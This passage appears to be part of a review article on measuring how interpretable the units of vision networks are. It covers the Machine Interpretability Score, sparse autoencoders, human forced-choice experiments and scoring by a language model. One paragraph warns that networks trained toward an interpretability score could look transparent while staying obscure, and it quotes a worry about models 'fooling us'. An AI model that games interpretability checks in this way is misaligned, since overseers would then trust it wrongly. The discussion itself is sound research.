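The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When the two queries resemble the references equally, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The constant α sets how quickly p moves away from 0.5, and the researchers fitted it on a random 5% of the units in IMI. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such tasks with different images.

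For single units, the correlation between this score and the human score was 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that even an excellent predictor would reach only about 0.82, because thirty answers per unit give only a rough estimate of how well people do. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98, probably partly because the data included harder versions of the task. The nine networks had similar scores on the easy version, and the harder versions spread the scores out.

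In a later and more convincing test, the researchers computed the score for units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that no participant had seen. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network and recruited 236 people to judge them. People found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring units harder. The correlation between the predicted and human scores was 0.85.

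DreamSim has no access to the network and only compares how the chosen images look. If that comparison predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data permit, participants may have needed to do little more than judge visual similarity. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that the task measures how alike the images that most strongly activate a unit are, which is only part of understanding the unit.

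### 835 networks

Scoring every unit of 835 vision networks with the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. Having people score the units would have cost more than a billion dollars. The networks' average scores, covering more than 70 million units, ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The nine-model study had found no such relationship for photographs, but nine networks are too few to show a moderate trend. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, while some networks also had a cluster of units barely above chance.

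Wider layers, those with more units, tended to have clearer units, as one would expect from superposition. Zimmermann and colleagues took this as a hint that adding units to a layer may help more than adding layers. That idea revives the second of the two original hopes in a narrower form. Width is correlated with other properties of a layer, such as its depth in the network, so testing the idea would require an experiment that changes width alone.

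When the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through its training, the score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, its units scored above chance, apparently because many responded to colour, so a unit can score high without doing anything interesting.

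The ranking also depends on the score matching human judgement in hundreds of networks that no one has tested with people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used other computed measures, which the researchers also compared with human judgements. It found that vision transformers are usually less interpretable, but so are smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. The result for transformers agrees with the Tübingen findings, while the result for convolutional networks is closer to Olah's impression that stronger networks had clearer concepts. This second result suggests that the relationship between accuracy and interpretability depends on the measure and on the networks in the sample.

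### Training for a better score

The Tübingen researchers concluded from the nine-model study that networks would not become interpretable unless they were trained to be. The group's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes ongoing work to use the automated score during training, so that a network learns to arrange its features in a way people can follow. This requires a version of the score that changes smoothly with the network's parameters, which the researchers had not yet found in 2024.

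They also warned that a network could score very well while its workings remained obscure, and that people might then trust it too much. A network could, for example, raise its average score by keeping many units that detect a single colour. Olah and his co-authors had raised a similar worry about training networks to look right in an interpretability tool. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* quotes their warning that, without care, "this may lead to the model fooling us". A new round of human tests on the trained network would be one safeguard, preferably with the less extreme queries on which ResNet-50 did so badly.

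## Sparse autoencoders and the challenge to the task itself, 2024 to 2026

Every Tübingen experiment tested people on one unit at a time. If a network spreads its features over many shared units, as the superposition hypothesis holds, single units may have been the wrong thing to test. The researchers had conceded in the nine-model study that a hard-to-read unit doesn't show that the network is hard to read. On its page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the group accordingly describes the finding about scale as one about "per-unit interpretability".

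### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

A layer with two units can represent three features if a car activates the first unit, a dog activates the second, and a cat activates both. The photographs that most strongly activate the first unit would then show both cars and cats, so the unit would seem to have no single meaning. The two activations together would still distinguish the three features, unless a car and a dog appeared in the same photograph, which would produce the same activations as a cat. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once.

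More generally, let z be the list of N feature strengths for an image and y the list of M unit activations, with fewer units than features. If the features simply add up, then

y = Φz,

where each column of Φ is the pattern of activations, or direction, that belongs to one feature. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, explain when one can work back from y to z. If at most K features are active at once, a result from signal processing makes recovery very likely once M exceeds some constant times K log(N/K). With 10,000 features and ten active at once, K log(N/K) is about 69, so a few hundred units could be enough if the constant is small.

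Researchers don't know Φ, so they have to estimate it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this from a large collection of recorded activations. It turns the activations into a longer list of feature strengths, ẑ, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

ẑ = max(0, Wy + b) and ŷ = Dẑ.

Training adjusts W, b and D to make

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ|ẑ|

as small as possible. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries of ẑ to zero. Each column of D is then an estimate of one feature's direction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. A researcher can look up the photographs that most strongly activate an entry of ẑ, exactly as with a unit.

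Klindt and his co-authors, who thank Zimmermann and Brendel for feedback, argue that such features should be easier to understand than units. They assume that people find a detector for elephants clearer than a detector for elephants and balls. If units mix features, units must then be harder to interpret, on average, than the features themselves. A 2015 language experiment they cite gives some support for this. People picked the odd word out of a list 57% of the time when the list came from ordinary word representations, and 71% of the time when it came from sparse ones.

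The assumption could fail, because a network might use features that mean nothing to people, and separating those would not help. The theorem behind the claim that features add up also assumes as many units as features, so it does not cover superposition, in which a network copes with fewer units than features. SAEs recover features less well than the theory allows, because their encoder takes only one simple step. Different SAEs also do not always find the same features. In the 2023 study by Klindt and colleagues, simply grouping images had produced slightly clearer directions than a small SAE, according to their computed index.

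The 2025 paper also describes a problem with judging interpretability by similarity. Given *apple*, *orange* and *android*, someone thinking of fruit will call *android* the odd one out, while someone thinking of operating systems will choose *orange*. People in the forced-choice task can presumably work out the right context by looking at all the reference images together. That context is lost in a score that adds up separate comparisons between pairs of images, like the one Klindt had developed with the Tübingen group.

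### Units against learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the objection with people. They used the forced-choice task, with nine high-activation and nine low-activation photographs, to compare 80 units of ResNet50 with 80 learned directions. They later did the same for VGG16, an older convolutional network. Of the 481 people they recruited on Prolific, 392 passed the checks. Each participant judged only units or only directions.

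For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorization instead of an SAE. This method also rebuilds activations from a dictionary, but it allows no negative values. It gave ten directions, and they kept the one that was strongest in the most photographs. Each unit was therefore paired with a direction that captured part of what it responded to.

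| Experiment | Correct for units | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

Colin and his co-authors had noticed that participants could take a shortcut. If the high-activation references all show fish and the low-activation ones all show dogs, a participant can pick the right query by its subject without working out that the unit detects scales. In the last two experiments, they therefore chose low-activation references from the same or related ImageNet categories as the high-activation ones. They found by inspection that this removed only part of the shortcut.

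The directions did better each time, by four to nine points. Some of that gain may come from the method, since factorization tends to pick out groups of similar photographs, and similarity makes the task easier. But Colin and colleagues also estimated that each network relied on the directions at least as much as on the units when classifying images, so the directions are unlikely to be mere groupings of similar pictures. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly reports that single units in AlexNet do worse than the main directions in which the network's activations vary.

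The comparison between the two networks matters more for the nine-model study. People found the units of ResNet50 and VGG16 about equally clear, but they found the directions of ResNet50, the more accurate network, clearer (p = 0.016). Its directions were spread over more units, which could explain why tests of single units did not show the difference. Ranking networks by the clarity of their units can evidently mislead, though two networks are too few to show that more capable networks generally have clearer directions.

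When Colin and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, the VGG16 experiment replaced the third experiment of the 2024 preprint, then called *Local vs distributed representations*. That earlier experiment used MACO images in place of four of the nine photographs on each side. Fel, a co-author, had recommended combining synthetic images with other explanations, but participants did significantly worse with the mixture than with photographs alone. The lowest score, 68.3%, was for single units in the deepest layers.

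### Solving trials by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do in the forced-choice task without knowing what activates a unit. For two networks from the nine-model study, they replaced the high-activation references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. If the task measured only that knowledge, people should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

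The low-activation references were still on the screen, so participants could apparently look for the query that resembled them and choose the other one. Some participants in the first laboratory experiment had also done this. Without any references, participants in that experiment had performed close to chance.

The two baselines differ, which makes the raw scores hard to compare. In the nine-model study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Subtracting the baselines reverses the order:

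- ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points
- ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

Subtraction has a bias of its own, however. With a baseline of 60%, a network can gain at most 40 points, while a baseline of 53.6% leaves room for 46.4. A different correction, which Colin and his co-authors did not use, divides each gain by the room available:

- ResNet-50: 23.0 / 40.0 = 0.575
- ViT-B/32: 26.4 / 46.4 = 0.569

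These numbers fit a near tie better than either ranking. Dividing is the natural choice if a participant either understands the unit and answers correctly, or doesn't and falls back on elimination. The baselines are also uncertain by about two points each, and they come from a different experiment than the original scores.

The control is a smaller problem for the main finding about scale. Most differences between the nine networks were not significant to begin with. Elimination could have hidden a large benefit of scale only if it raised GoogLeNet's score much more than the scores of the larger networks. This remains possible, because Colin and his co-authors did not measure GoogLeNet's baseline.

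The advantage of photographs over feature visualizations does not depend on elimination either. In the second laboratory experiment, photographs had an advantage even when participants saw one high-activation reference and no low-activation ones. The advantage was larger with nine references of each kind, and both elimination and the additional high-activation images may have contributed to the difference.

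Whether elimination counts as understanding depends on what one wants to know. The Tübingen group measured understanding by prediction, and someone who knows that pictures of corn never activate a unit can predict something true about it. But most photographs show neither corn nor whatever the unit detects, and this knowledge doesn't help with those. An auditor who wants to know what activates a unit would learn little from a list of things that don't. Elimination is at best a small part of understanding, and it is a problem for a score that people read as a measure of how well someone knows what a unit detects.

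### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that had no second photograph to rule out. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model. To compare similar features across models, they used the same 559 photographs for all six and, for each photograph, took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification.

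For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active in each photograph. They saw all three together, so the study can't show how much the synthetic image helped.

In the localizability task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on that photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of the heatmap with values no higher than the one at the click, and m the share with values no higher than the heatmap's average. Then

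s = 0.5 · p/m if p is less than m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would not generally average 0.5. If the average activation is higher than the activation in 70% of the heatmap, random clicks score 0.40 on average. That score is lower still for features concentrated in a small area, so this flaw puts models with such features at a disadvantage, yet they did best. A more serious concern is that people could do well by clicking on the photograph's main object, much as people in the MACO pilot did well without references. Repeating the control with uninformative references would show how much this matters.

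In the semanticity task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Of about 440 recruits, 377 passed the checks and gave about 13,400 responses. The table shows each model's median, with localizability multiplied by 100.

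| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat every foundation model on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that model had the lowest localizability and agreement, so confidence is a poor guide to whether people have understood a feature. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation models is less secure than it looks in the table. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B got 73.8 and DINOv3 got 72.4, while ViT-S fell to 69.2, below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

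None of the three measures correlated significantly with how well the models classified images, divided them into regions or grouped parts of the same object. Colin and his co-authors conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant. Even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance at dividing images into regions was not significant. For classification, the correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60, close to what the Tübingen group had found across 835 networks. The results are as consistent with a moderate trade-off between capability and interpretability as with no relationship.

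Localizability correlated strongly (0.91) with how concentrated a model's features were. All three measures were also higher for models that represented broad similarities between things more as people do. These are promising leads, but the researchers tested more than two dozen correlations on the same six models.

The study supports the 2023 conclusion with different tasks, newer models and SAE features instead of units. If polysemantic units were the only reason capable models looked hard to understand, at least one foundation model should have scored higher than ViT-B, but none did. The SAEs could still be responsible, since a second SAE, trained from a different random start, reproduced only 50 to 84% of a model's features. But restricting the analysis to those features changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points.

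The results are less informative about scale itself, because five of the six models are similar in size and differ mainly in training. In the only pair that differs mainly in size, ViT-S and ViT-B, the larger ViT-B scored almost six points higher on localizability, but not on plausibility.

### Letting a language model take the test

Experiments like these are slow, and Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used a language model in place of participants. They adapted a method that other researchers had introduced in 2023 for explaining units in language models:

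1. A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid laid over a photograph.
2. A language model reads the captions for five photographs that strongly activate an SAE feature, along with the activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. It then states in one sentence what activates the feature.
3. Using that explanation, the language model predicts the activation in each square of ten other photographs, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones, from their captions alone.
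4. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the captions describe.

To check it against people, they recruited 21 participants and kept the answers of 16. Each participant did the same two tasks, explaining and predicting, for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 photographs, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests that people and the language model tended to do well on the same photographs. The correlation can't show that features with higher scores are easier for people to understand, because the study covered only two features and most participants recognized both.

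Chiaburu and colleagues then computed the language-model score for 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image collection, and compared it with six common measures of SAE quality. These included how accurately an SAE rebuilds the activations, how sparse its features are, and how similar the photographs that activate a feature are. None of the six correlated strongly with the language-model score. Only three pairs of the common measures correlated strongly with each other, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what was expected.

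Whether SAE features were clearer than a model's own units depended on the measure. In the last layer of one model, SAE features scored higher than units on the language-model measure (0.35 against 0.28) but slightly lower on the measure based on similar photographs (0.050 against 0.060).

The disagreement may be partly due to the SAEs that Chiaburu and colleagues tested. About half of the features were active at once in one of the three types, and about a fifth in another, compared with at most 1% in the SAEs that Colin and his co-authors trained in 2026. Captions also lose visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could come from a vague caption or a weak language model instead of an unclear feature. They did not include the Tübingen group's Machine Interpretability Score in the comparison, which has much stronger support from human data, but only for single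 units.
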